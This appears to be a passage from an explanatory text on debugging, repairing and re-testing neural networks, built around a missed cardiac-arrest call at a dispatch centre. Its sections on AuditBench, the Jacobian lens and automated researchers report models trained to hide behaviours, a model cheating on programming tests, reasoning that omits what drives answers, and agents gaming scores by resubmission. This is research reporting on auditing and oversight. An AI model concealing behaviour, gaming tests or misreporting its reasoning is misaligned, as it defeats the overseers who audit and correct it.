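$$\text{attribution}_i = (x_i - \bar x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar x + \alpha(x - \bar x)\big)\,d\alpha$$

The baseline is a call in which the caller has mentioned neither sign, so both inputs are 0 and the score is −1. The slopes for "not breathing" and "talking" are 2 and −4 along the first half of the line, and 5 and −5.5 along the second half. Averaging the two halves gives attributions of 3.5 and −4.75, which add up to −1.25, the difference between the two scores.

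The answer depends on the baseline. If the engineer starts from the call in which the caller said only that the patient wasn't breathing, the attributions are 0 and −3.5. Both calculations are correct, but they compare the missed call with different calls. The engineer can't learn from either one that the caller said "was talking", because the network's inputs didn't include the tense.

A third approach, LIME, runs the network on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the results. Hildt describes its use on three networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, each with an accuracy above 82%. LIME highlighted partly different brain regions for each network. The networks may rely on different regions, or LIME's approximation may be poor, and the highlighted images alone don't show which.

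### Tests of attribution methods

An attribution can look convincing even if it has little to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top, and checked whether the highlighted pixels changed. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared their attributions with those from networks trained on the true labels. If a method is useful for debugging, its attributions should change in both tests.

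Plain gradients passed the test, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, kept highlighting the same pixels however many layers the researchers randomised. Its images resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that needs no training. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the signs of the scores almost immediately stopped correlating with the original signs, a change that someone looking only at the picture could have missed.

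*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this, having found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained network and produced a visibly different map for a network with random weights. So failing the weight test doesn't rule out a method for every task. Passing it shows only that the attribution depends on the network, not that the attribution identifies the cause of an error.

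Researchers later planted faults in networks to test whether attribution would reveal them. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on birds that always appeared against the sky and dogs that always appeared in a bamboo forest. The attributions correctly highlighted the backgrounds. But when the researchers mislabeled 10% of the training images, the attributions for those images looked much like those from a network trained with the right labels. In a study with 54 participants, people rejected a model trained on wrong labels mainly because they saw that its predictions were wrong. They were less sure about a model that relied on backgrounds, and some still recommended it.

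In those experiments, the background was plain to see. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked 200 people to rate models from 1 (definitely don't deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy), and warned only some of them about possible misleading signals in the images. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
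|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who had received no warning became less confident in the faulty model after seeing explanations, but not enough to reject it. Only those who had been warned and saw the importance of named concepts gave it a median rating below 3. In separate tests, some methods highlighted a hospital tag even when the network didn't rely on it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown signals, and proposes a common measure for comparing explanations. Such a measure can show that an explanation contains the information, but an investigator still has to notice it.

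Attribution is therefore more useful for checking a suspicion than for forming one, and there is often a more direct check. An engineer who suspects that the recogniser has learned to associate the beep of care-home telephones with cardiac arrest can add the beep to 200 ordinary calls that raised no alert. If 180 of them now raise an alert, the beep is changing the recogniser's decisions. The 2022 study used the same measure and counted a model as faulty if adding the signal changed more than 85% of such predictions.

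### Tracing an error to training examples

Training-data attribution asks how the network's output would differ if a particular example had been missing from its training data. The direct way to find out is to retrain without the example, but nobody can afford to do that for every call. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method from statistics that estimates the answer without retraining. If $L$ is the error, $\hat\theta$ the trained weights and $n$ the number of training examples, removing example $z$ changes the error on a test case by about

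$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The two gradients show how each case would change the weights. The Hessian, $H$, contains the second derivatives of the average training error and measures how strongly the training data as a whole constrain the weights. A negative result means that removing the training example would reduce the error on the test case.

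Suppose a model has one weight, $\theta$, which is the probability of cardiac arrest it gives to every call that mentions snoring. Its error on a call is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for an arrest and 0 otherwise. If six of the ten training calls were arrests, then $\theta = 0.6$ and $H = 1$. The gradient is −0.4 for the missed arrest and 0.6 for a training call labelled "no arrest". The formula predicts that removing one such training call changes the error on the missed arrest by −0.4 × 0.6 / 10 = −0.024. Retraining on the other nine calls gives $\theta = 0.667$ and an actual change of −0.0244.

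All four calls labelled "no arrest" get the same result, even if only one of them has the wrong label. The method lists calls worth checking, but someone still has to listen to them.

The formula assumes that training has reached the point of lowest error and that the error curves upwards in every direction around it. Large networks usually meet neither condition. The Hessian of a network with a million weights also has a trillion entries, so engineers must approximate it. Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits, but Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, report that the match is often poor for neural networks. They found that the estimates are often a good approximation of roughly how the network would change if it had to stay close to its present weights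 and outputs, which can still help to find wrongly labelled examples. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) concludes that the estimates can predict only the effect of a short period of further training, and become less accurate as that training continues.

A newer method, MAGIC, avoids the approximation by calculating the gradient through the entire training process. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) tested it on two networks by removing random 1% samples of the training data and comparing the errors it predicted with the actual errors. For an image network, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For a language model with about two billion weights, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC needs the original training data, the exact order in which they were used, the starting weights and a training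 procedure that responds smoothly to small changes. A service that buys its recogniser will rarely have these. MAGIC also needs a separate calculation for each missed call. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to avoid this by handling many predictions together.

Even an accurate estimate of influence can be hard to interpret. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without sentences that had a certain property, then tested whether three approximate influence methods could find those sentences. They tested the methods on cases that only the model trained with the sentences got right. For one grammatical construction, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property. The figure was at most 35% for facts and at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself", although a simple keyword search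 found the reflexives perfectly. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences ranked as most influential for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both.

Sentences that mention only Paris may contribute to what a model learns about it, so not all of these results are errors. But when an engineer searches for the training calls that caused the miss about the snoring woman, the results may include many that merely share a word with that call. Before blaming a batch of calls, the engineer should retrain without it and, separately, without a random batch of the same size, because two training runs can differ by chance.

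### Looking inside the network

Internal analysis uses the values that a network computes between its input and output. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from those values. An engineer could collect the values for 1,000 calls, half of which mention snoring, train a probe on 800 of them to identify the calls that mention it, and test the probe on the other 200. If the probe classifies 95% of the test calls correctly, the values contain information about whether a call mentions snoring. If it does no better than chance, the network may have lost that information at an earlier stage, or the probe may be too simple to detect it.

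A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Suppose the small network had a third hidden unit whose output equaled $x_2$, and the final layer multiplied that output by zero. A probe could read from this unit whether the caller had mentioned talking, but the unit would have no effect on the alert. To separate cause from correlation, the engineer has to change an internal value and see whether the output changes.

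A common way to do this is to copy values from a call that the network handled correctly. In the small network, the call with only "not breathing" had $h_1 = 1.5$ and $h_2 = 0$, while the missed call had 0.5 and 1. Copying these values into the missed call gives:

| Values copied | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.25 | 0.10 |
| $h_1$ only | −0.75 | 0.32 |
| $h_2$ only | −0.25 | 0.44 |
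| Both | 1.25 | 0.78 |

Both units contributed to the miss, and changing either alone isn't enough to raise an alert. In a large network, copying values can also produce a combination that no real call would, so the result may be poor evidence of how the network normally works.

In most large networks, individual units each respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to approximate a layer's values as a combination of a few features, chosen from thousands. People then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. This approximation loses some information, and the names may be wrong. Circuit tracing tracks how features raise or lower others from layer to layer and eventually affect the output. It usually uses a simplified copy of the network, so engineers have to confirm its findings by changing the same features in the original.

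A method from July 2026 reads a language model's internal values as words. An older technique, the logit lens, applies the model's last step to an earlier layer, as if both layers represented information in the same way. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced, corrects for the difference. If $h_\ell$ is the list of values at layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate how a small change in it affects the final layer, both at the current word and at later ones, and average this over 1,000 texts:

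$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

Multiplying $h_\ell$ by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's last step gives a ranked list of words that the values in $h_\ell$ tend to make the model produce, now or later. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens. When a model read code containing a bug, or search results containing hidden instructions, the lens showed words related to the problem. In a model they had trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick".

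The researchers also tested for cause by swapping or suppressing the values linked to particular words. When they suppressed the whole set of values, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at more complex reasoning. The lens finds only concepts that match a single token, its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, and it misses much of the model's computation. Hugging Face's *J-Space* sets out to reproduce a small example on an open model, so the method isn't confined to Anthropic's own systems. The lens could help investigate a voice agent if the service has access to the model's weights. It wouldn't apply directly to the Copenhagen classifier, which outputs a probability instead of words.

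### Searching for planted faults

An investigation is easiest to judge when the people judging it already know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or inventing citations on certain topics, and not to admit it. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was correct.

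| Tools in addition to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many automatically written openings for the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many automatically written openings for the model's own answer | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Shifting internal values towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

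The best tools used another model to write many varied prompts, without looking inside the models under investigation. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit overall, with some exceptions. For one group of models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. With each of two tools that wrote varied prompts, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

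Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models trained on documents describing it were easier to investigate than models trained on examples of it. In the hardest group, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The investigator often failed even when it had the right evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The investigator had sparse autoencoder features related to the format of programming problems, but it kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In two thirds of the attempts where it could have the model continue plain text, it never used this option.

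These rates may underestimate what a stronger investigator would achieve, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model. They may also overestimate success on faults that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that behaviour added by a short period of extra training may be easier to find than behaviour that emerged more diffusely. The scoring also didn't penalise the nine wrong guesses that could accompany a correct one, but a service would have to investigate all ten. A centre would do well to run many varied calls and look for patterns in the failures before paying for internal analysis of a voice agent.

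### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before giving an answer, but this text is itself an output and may leave out something that affected the result. Researchers using the Jacobian lens found words related to manipulation and panic in the internal values of models whose written output contained no sign of them. They also found words such as "fake" and "fictional" during safety tests. When they suppressed these words internally, the models sometimes behaved badly in ways they hadn't before, so the internal content was affecting behaviour without appearing in the text.

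Asking a model about its own faults is an unreliable way to find them. The AuditBench models' answers rarely disclosed behaviour the models really had. When the models' activations were shifted towards honesty, their answers often described faults they didn't have, so the investigator pursued false leads.

Still, what a model would say about its reasoning can be closely connected to what it does. In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in conversations without any interruption. Suppressing the internal values that the training had added removed most of the improvement. This shows that the model's statements and its behaviour had a shared cause in this setting, but any particular explanation a model gives may still be inaccurate.

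A centre can test a model's written reasoning by changing a detail of the input that shouldn't affect the answer. Suppose it adds "the neighbour thinks it's nothing" to 100 emergency cases, and the triage model lowers the urgency in 40 of them. If the reasoning mentions the neighbour in only 10 of those 40, it left out something that changed the answer in the other 30. The centre should also rerun the original cases, since some answers would have changed by chance. It can also edit the reasoning, for example by replacing "no chest pain" with "severe chest pain", and have the model continue from there. If the answer never changes, it probably doesn't depend on that step.

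### The case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can understand directly instead of trying to explain opaque ones. A separate explanation must sometimes differ from the model, since an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She also disputed that understandable models are necessarily less accurate. With structured data, such as a person's age and number of previous offences, many models often perform about equally well, and one of them may be a short list of rules.

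One reply is that a service should judge a tool by its results. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective. Hildt notes that several authors doubt whether explanations are needed to improve decisions or increase trust. In Copenhagen, dispatchers were reluctant to act on alerts. The lack of explanation may have contributed, but so may the many false alerts, and Hildt found no study of the reasons.

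Another reply is that Rudin's argument is strongest when each input already has a meaning, whereas a speech recogniser receives 8,000 sound values a second, none of which means anything alone. For images, Rudin proposes networks that base their decisions on comparisons between parts of a new image and typical parts of training images. A speech system could compare sounds in the same way, but showing that a noise resembles one from an earlier call doesn't establish that it was a gasp.

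A service could use a neural network for transcription and an understandable model for the decision. For example, the model might give 3 points if the patient doesn't respond, 2 for snoring or gasping, 2 for grey or blue skin and −5 if the patient is talking now, and raise an alert if the total reaches 4. The woman in the missed call would score 4 for snoring and grey skin. If the system also ticked "talking now" because her husband said she "was talking", the total would fall to −1. An engineer could see the mistake at once, and a dispatcher who saw the ticks could correct it during the call.

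But a program has to turn free text into ticks, and the best program for this is probably another neural network. If it gets each of the four items right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all four right in only 81% of calls. The engineer would know which item was wrong but would still need the methods above to find out why.

The service can compare a points system with an opaque one on the same calls. If the points system's sensitivity were two percentage points lower, it would have missed about 22 more of the 1,110 cardiac arrests in the Copenhagen trial. Easier diagnosis might not justify those misses, unless dispatchers who could see and correct the ticks recognised at least 22 arrests that they would otherwise have missed.

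## Correcting a network and checking the correction

Suppose the investigation into the missed call about the snoring woman finds that the classifier gives snoring too little weight because some of its training calls had the wrong labels. The service could respond in several ways, from lowering the threshold to replacing the network. It would have to retest more after a larger change.

### Remedies from least to most invasive

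Re-approval time depends on the approving authority and the evidence it wants. For a recogniser, the slowest part is usually waiting for enough cardiac arrests to test it on. The times below are rough estimates for gathering the evidence at Copenhagen's rate of 69 arrests a month. They assume that a change to the network's weights requires about 620 new arrests, the number needed earlier to show a sensitivity above 80%.

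| Remedy | What it can fix | What it can disturb | Time to gather evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the threshold | Arrests that score just below it | The number of false alerts | Days, from logged probabilities |
| Add a rule around the network | One recognisable kind of call | Other calls that match the rule | Days or weeks, from saved transcripts |
| Correct labels or add data, then retrain | Errors that come from the training data | Any call | About nine months |
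| Fine-tune on new examples | Errors like those in the examples | Any call, especially kinds missing from the examples | About nine months |
| Edit selected weights | One learned association | Inputs that resemble the edited one | About nine months |
| Replace the network | Limits of the old design | Every call, the threshold and dispatchers' habits | Nine months plus a trial with dispatchers |

A lower threshold would have caught the call about the snoring woman, but it would also have caused many more false alerts. Changing the threshold doesn't change how the network ranks calls, so if a cardiac arrest call scores lower than thousands of harmless calls, the network can't flag it without flagging them too.

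A rule might raise an alert whenever a transcript contains both "snoring" and "grey". It would also raise one for a caller whose grey-haired father is snoring in his sleep. And it would have missed the original call, because the speech recogniser had written "storing" instead of "snoring".

Retraining deals with the wrong labels directly, but it can change the output for any call. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that retraining even a fairly small image network can take days or weeks, and that the original data may no longer exist, especially if they were private medical records. Fine-tuning takes less computation because the engineer continues training from the present weights, using only a small set of new examples. But the network may forget what it learned from the larger set, and the outcome depends heavily on settings such as the step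 size. If an attempt fails, the engineer can't tell whether other settings would have worked.

A service can shorten the nine months by setting aside recent calls that no developer has used. Once someone adjusts the network in response to its results on these calls, they no longer provide an independent test.

### Editing selected weights

Weight editing is meant to change one thing that a network has learned, without training it further. Most of the research concerns facts in language models. For example, if a voice agent tells callers that the nearest burns unit is at St Anne's, which has closed, an edit would aim to make it name Northfield instead.

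The best-known method is ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, which *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced. It treats a layer's table of weights, $W$, as a memory that turns a key into a value. As *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains, the key $k_*$ is the list of numbers that enters the layer at the last word of the subject, here "unit". ROME uses gradient steps to find a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Northfield", then changes the weights so that the key produces this value:

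$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,u^{\top}}{u^{\top}k_*} \qquad (W+\Delta)k_* = v_*$$

The change is called rank-one because it moves every output in the same direction, by an amount that depends on the key. The vector $u$ determines which other keys the change affects. ROME chooses $u$ using keys from ordinary text, so that the change disturbs common keys as little as possible.

For a small example, let $W$ leave every key as it is, and let $u = k_* = (2, 1)$. To turn the value (2, 1) into (4, 1), the edit is

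$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The key (1, −2) still gives (1, −2), because it is at right angles to $u$. But the key (1, 1), which is closer to the edited one, now gives (2.2, 1) instead of (1, 1). If that key belonged to the children's burns unit, the agent might start giving the wrong hospital for that unit.

ROME was not meant as a practical way to update models. It edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction. After an edit makes the agent say that the nearest burns unit is at Northfield, the agent may still give its old answer when someone asks what Northfield treats.

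Later tests have been stricter. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct language models' wrong answers. Earlier evaluations had reported success rates of about 96%, but Yang and colleagues found an average of 38.5% for one model under realistic conditions. The earlier tests had supplied the correct preceding words as the model answered. If the answer was "Horacio Coppola" and the model began with "Carlos", the test replaced "Carlos" with "Horacio" and still gave credit for "Coppola". The tests also cut off the output at the length of the right answer, which hid anything false that followed.

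On Llama 3, a model with eight billion weights, ROME's success rate fell from 98.7% under the old test to 69.1% under the new one, and to 57.0% when the question was reworded. The success rate of another method, GRACE, fell from 99.9% to 1.8%.

An edited model may also have learned less than its answer suggests. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to say that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother language was English instead of French. The models then also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine editing methods failed this kind of negation test on all four datasets, and all did much worse when asked whether the new fact was true or false. Liu and colleagues suspect that the edit ties the name to the new answer and largely ignores the words between them. Unedited language models can also mishandle negation,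 so the edits may not explain every failure, but the true-or-false results also suggest that the models hadn't fully learned the new fact.

*Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026) found similar problems with editing opinions. After an edit, models often left out evidence for their new opinion or gave evidence against it, and several editing methods also changed answers on related subjects.

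Edits also interfere with one another as they accumulate. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the average success rate fell to about 10% after 1,000 sequential edits. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) reports that fine-tuning, ROME and its successor MEMIT increasingly damaged Llama 3's general abilities over 10,000 edits. With AlphaEdit, a newer method, those abilities held up well at first and then declined. *FisherEdit* (2026) also reports that AlphaEdit lowered scores in coding and science. Both papers propose new methods that did better in the papers' own tests.

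Edits don't always cause this damage. Yang and colleagues found only minor side effects from single edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found no observable loss on six general benchmarks, but all six use single-token answers, so they would not reveal damage to longer replies. A centre that wants to correct the name of one hospital may be able to edit the network without serious side effects. It would be safer to keep such facts in a document that the agent looks up, where staff can correct them without changing the weights.

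### Repairs that come with a proof

Provable repair starts from a list of requirements and calculates a small weight change that satisfies all of them. For example, the small network from the first section computed the score $1.5h_1 - 2h_2 - 1$. It missed the man who "was talking a minute ago", whose call had $h_1 = 0.5$ and $h_2 = 1$ and so scored −2.25. Suppose the engineer requires a score of at least 0.25 for this call, which is enough for an alert, and wants the largest change to any of the numbers 1.5, −2 and −1 to be as small as possible.

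If none of the three numbers changes by more than $t$, the score can rise by at most $0.5t + t + t = 2.5t$. It has to rise by 2.5, so $t$ must be at least 1, and $t = 1$ gives the repaired score $2.5h_1 - h_2$.

As a side effect, the repair makes the network trigger an alert for a call with $x_1 = 0.3$ and $x_2 = 0$, which has only a faint suggestion that the patient isn't breathing. The call's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.56. The engineer can add a requirement that this call score no more than −0.25. A repair that meets both requirements exists, but the largest change is now about 1.36.

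The engineer may also want the network not to raise an alert for the panicking caller whose patient is sitting up and talking. That call gives the network the same inputs as the missed cardiac arrest call, so the two requirements contradict each other, and the program reports that no repair exists. Fine-tuning would keep failing without revealing the contradiction.

Each requirement here is a linear inequality in the weights, so the standard method of linear programming can find the best solution quickly, even with many weights. This works for the last layer because the score is a weighted sum of $h_1$ and $h_2$. Changing an earlier layer also changes which ReLUs are active, which makes the problem much harder. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by using two copies of the network. One keeps the original weights and determines which units are active, and the other calculates the values. The engineer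 changes a layer only in the second copy, so the problem stays linear. The result is no longer an ordinary network, and using it requires running both copies.

The method can also repair a whole region of inputs if the network is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are. In the example, let $x_2 = 0$ and let $x_1$ run from 0 to 0.3. The score bends only at $x_1 = 0.25$, so if it is below zero at 0, 0.25 and 0.3, it is below zero everywhere between them. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe a digit classifier whose accuracy fell from 96.5% to 20% in fog. An engineer can draw a line from a clear image to its foggy version and repair the network for every amount of fog along it. For emergency calls, the line could run from a clean recording to the same recording with a loud siren.

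The guarantee would cover little beyond that recording with that siren. Finding all the bends is practical only along lines in large networks and across flat, two-dimensional regions in medium-sized ones. The smallest change in the weights doesn't necessarily produce the smallest change in behaviour, as the call with the faint suggestion shows. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that, in tests, their repairs carried over to similar inputs without much forgetting, but their proof doesn't cover this. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) goes further for ReLU networks by guaranteeing that a repair's effects stay local.

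Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) show in *Certified Mechanistic Edits* why testing can't prove that an edit has removed a behaviour. They built a small network that passed tests on a grid of 40,401 inputs and 300 random ones, yet a verifier found an input where the supposedly removed skill still worked, in a band 0.0006 wide between neighbouring grid points. They proved that for any fixed, finite set of test inputs, some edited network passes every test and still keeps the skill somewhere. Random testing can still put an upper limit on how common such inputs are, as the sample-size formulas do for misses. Uddin and colleagues can prove removal over continuous regions, but only for small networks and for skills with an exact definition, which a skill like "reassuring a caller who needs an ambulance" lacks.

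### Regressions behind a better score

A repair can raise the overall score and still make the network worse for some callers. In an invented example, a service retrains its recogniser and runs both versions on 1,110 new arrest calls.

| | New version finds it | New version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version finds it** | 917 | 27 |
| **Old version misses it** | 60 | 106 |

Sensitivity rises from 85.0% to 88.0%, a net gain of 33 detected arrests. But the new version also misses 27 arrests that the old one caught, regressions that the net figure doesn't show.

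McNemar's test shows whether the improvement could be due to chance. It uses only the calls on which the versions differ, because the others say nothing about which version is better. With $g$ gains and $l$ losses, it calculates

$$\frac{(g-l)^2}{g+l} = \frac{(60-27)^2}{60+27} \approx 12.5$$

If the versions were equally good, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and one of 12.5 or more about once in 2,500 tests. The new version is therefore very likely better overall on calls like these. The same test on the calls that weren't arrests would show whether it raises more false alerts.

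The service still has to check which callers the new errors affect. Suppose callers who aren't fluent in Danish reported 80 of the arrests. Among these, the new version detects 4 that the old one missed and misses 18 that the old one detected, so sensitivity falls from 64 out of 80 (80%) to 50 out of 80 (63%). For everyone else it rises from 85% to 90%. McNemar's statistic for the smaller group is 8.9, which is unlikely to be due to chance unless the service looked at dozens of groups. The new version would improve average sensitivity but miss more arrests reported by callers who already had more trouble making themselves understood.

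It also matters which arrests the dispatchers would recognise without an alert. Suppose they would recognise 45 of the 60 gained arrests and 12 of the 27 lost ones. That leaves 15 arrests that only the new version would bring to their attention and 15 that only the old one would. The update might still save time on some of the others, but the 33 extra detections wouldn't mean 33 more patients recognised.

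One option is to run both versions and raise an alert if either does. That would find 1,004 of the arrests, or 90.5%, but dispatchers would also get the false alerts from both.

### Re-testing and release

Before any repair, the service should freeze a regression set, a collection of calls with known outcomes that it will use to test every new version. The set should include cardiac arrests that earlier versions missed, ordinary calls that caused false alerts, and a broad sample of calls that the present version handles correctly. Developers mustn't train on these calls, or the network may pass by memorising them. Someone should listen to every call where the new version makes a worse decision than the present one. The service can also decide beforehand which failures will block a release, such as missing a cardiac arrest when the caller says clearly that the patient isn't breathing.

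A regression set becomes less informative with use, because developers keep the versions that do well on it. The service therefore also needs fresh cases that developers did not use to find the fault, make the repair or choose between candidate repairs. It should decide in advance what sensitivity and specificity it requires, which subgroups it will check and how large a drop it will accept in each.

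The new version can then process live calls alongside the old one while dispatchers see only the old one's alerts. This tests it on current telephone lines and real workloads without affecting patients. Such a test can reveal crashes or excessive alerts within days, but measuring sensitivity takes much longer. Four months in Copenhagen would bring about 276 cardiac arrests. At the rates in the example, the new version would recognize about 15 that the old one missed and miss about 7 that the old one recognized, giving a McNemar's test statistic of only 2.9. Four months might therefore not be enough to confirm a real improvement.

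Running in parallel also can't show how dispatchers will react to the new alerts. To find out, the service can release the new version to a tenth of its dispatchers, then half, then all of them. The first tenth would handle only about seven arrests a month, so that stage is mainly for finding practical problems, such as alerts that come too late to be useful.

The service should also keep the old version installed so that it can switch back. The old version should keep its own threshold, because the same threshold may be stricter or looser in the new one. The service should write down when to switch back, and staff should practise doing it. For example, they might switch back if alerts exceed 5% of calls over a week, when 3.5% is normal.

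### Approving updates in advance

If an authority had to review every update from scratch, a service might keep a faulty version for months while a better one awaited approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers seek advance approval for planned changes. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the agency's current guidance on such approval for devices that use AI.

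The FDA's 2024 edition divides a plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists the intended changes. The modification protocol gives the methods for making and testing them and the results a new version must achieve. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks. The FDA reviews the plan with the device. The manufacturer can then release updates that follow the plan without a new application for each.

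A plan for a recogniser might allow the manufacturer to retrain the text classifier twice a year on new calls from the same service. The protocol could require a test on 620 fresh arrests, with a confidence interval for sensitivity entirely above 80%, a specificity of at least 97% and no fall of more than five percentage points in any named subgroup. The impact assessment would have to consider the callers in the last example. With only 80 arrests in that group, the manufacturer could easily miss a five-point fall, so the plan might require a larger sample of their calls.

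If the retrained version reached a specificity of only 96.5%, releasing it would deviate from the plan. The FDA warns that a deviation would generally put the device in breach of the law, and that it may respond by seizing devices or seeking a court order. A significant change outside the plan, such as using the recogniser to detect strokes, would probably need a new application. The FDA's guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when one is necessary (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

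The FDA's guidance isn't binding, and it covers only software that counts as a medical device, so it wouldn't apply to a voice agent for parking complaints. But a dispatch centre could write the same kind of plan into a contract. This would be hardest with language models that an outside company updates on its own schedule, since the centre can't describe changes it doesn't know about. The centre could require the supplier to keep the old version available until the new one has passed its tests.

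Approving a plan means approving a way of making changes before anyone has seen the results, so the value of the approval depends on whether the tests in the protocol would catch a bad update.

### Automated researchers and lasting correction

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose and test corrections for ten faults in language models. The faults included agreeing with a user's false belief, making claims that a source doesn't support and answering confidently without knowing the answer. The last two would be dangerous in a voice agent.

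For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes. It then received the model's scores on three to five tests of the fault and tried again. The agents never saw the test questions. A separate check rejected any model that had become significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

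For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also beat the uncorrected model on a test unknown to the agents. The selected methods kept their benefit on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all the simulated conversations Chen and colleagues used as a further check. Anthropic, where two of the three researchers worked or held fellowships, reports that for deception the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison favours the agents, because their figure was the best of about 150 attempts, while the human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and no chance to improve it after seeing results.

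When the agents worked towards a single test, the correction didn't carry over to other tests. A service that fine-tunes a voice agent until it passes one set of scripts may likewise have corrected little else. Fixing one fault can worsen another. In a trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the researchers therefore had an agent address all ten faults together and rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse.

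Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method for another chance at a higher score. A human team under pressure to release could do the same by retraining with different random starting weights until one version passes. The service should therefore count every attempt and reserve a set of fresh calls for a final test of the version it has chosen.

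An earlier version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. "Well-characterized" fits the evidence better than "reliably", because the agents need a fault that someone has already found and can measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that where results are hard to judge, automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leading to false confidence.

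Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the corrections survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a supplier may do before its next release. Whenever the model changes, a centre should therefore repeat the tests for every fault it has had corrected, even if the update is unrelated to those faults.

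## Limiting harm from errors during operation

A service can limit the harm from a network's remaining errors by restricting which calls the network handles, checking its outputs as it produces them, and sending each doubtful call to a safe fallback.

### A narrow task in New Orleans

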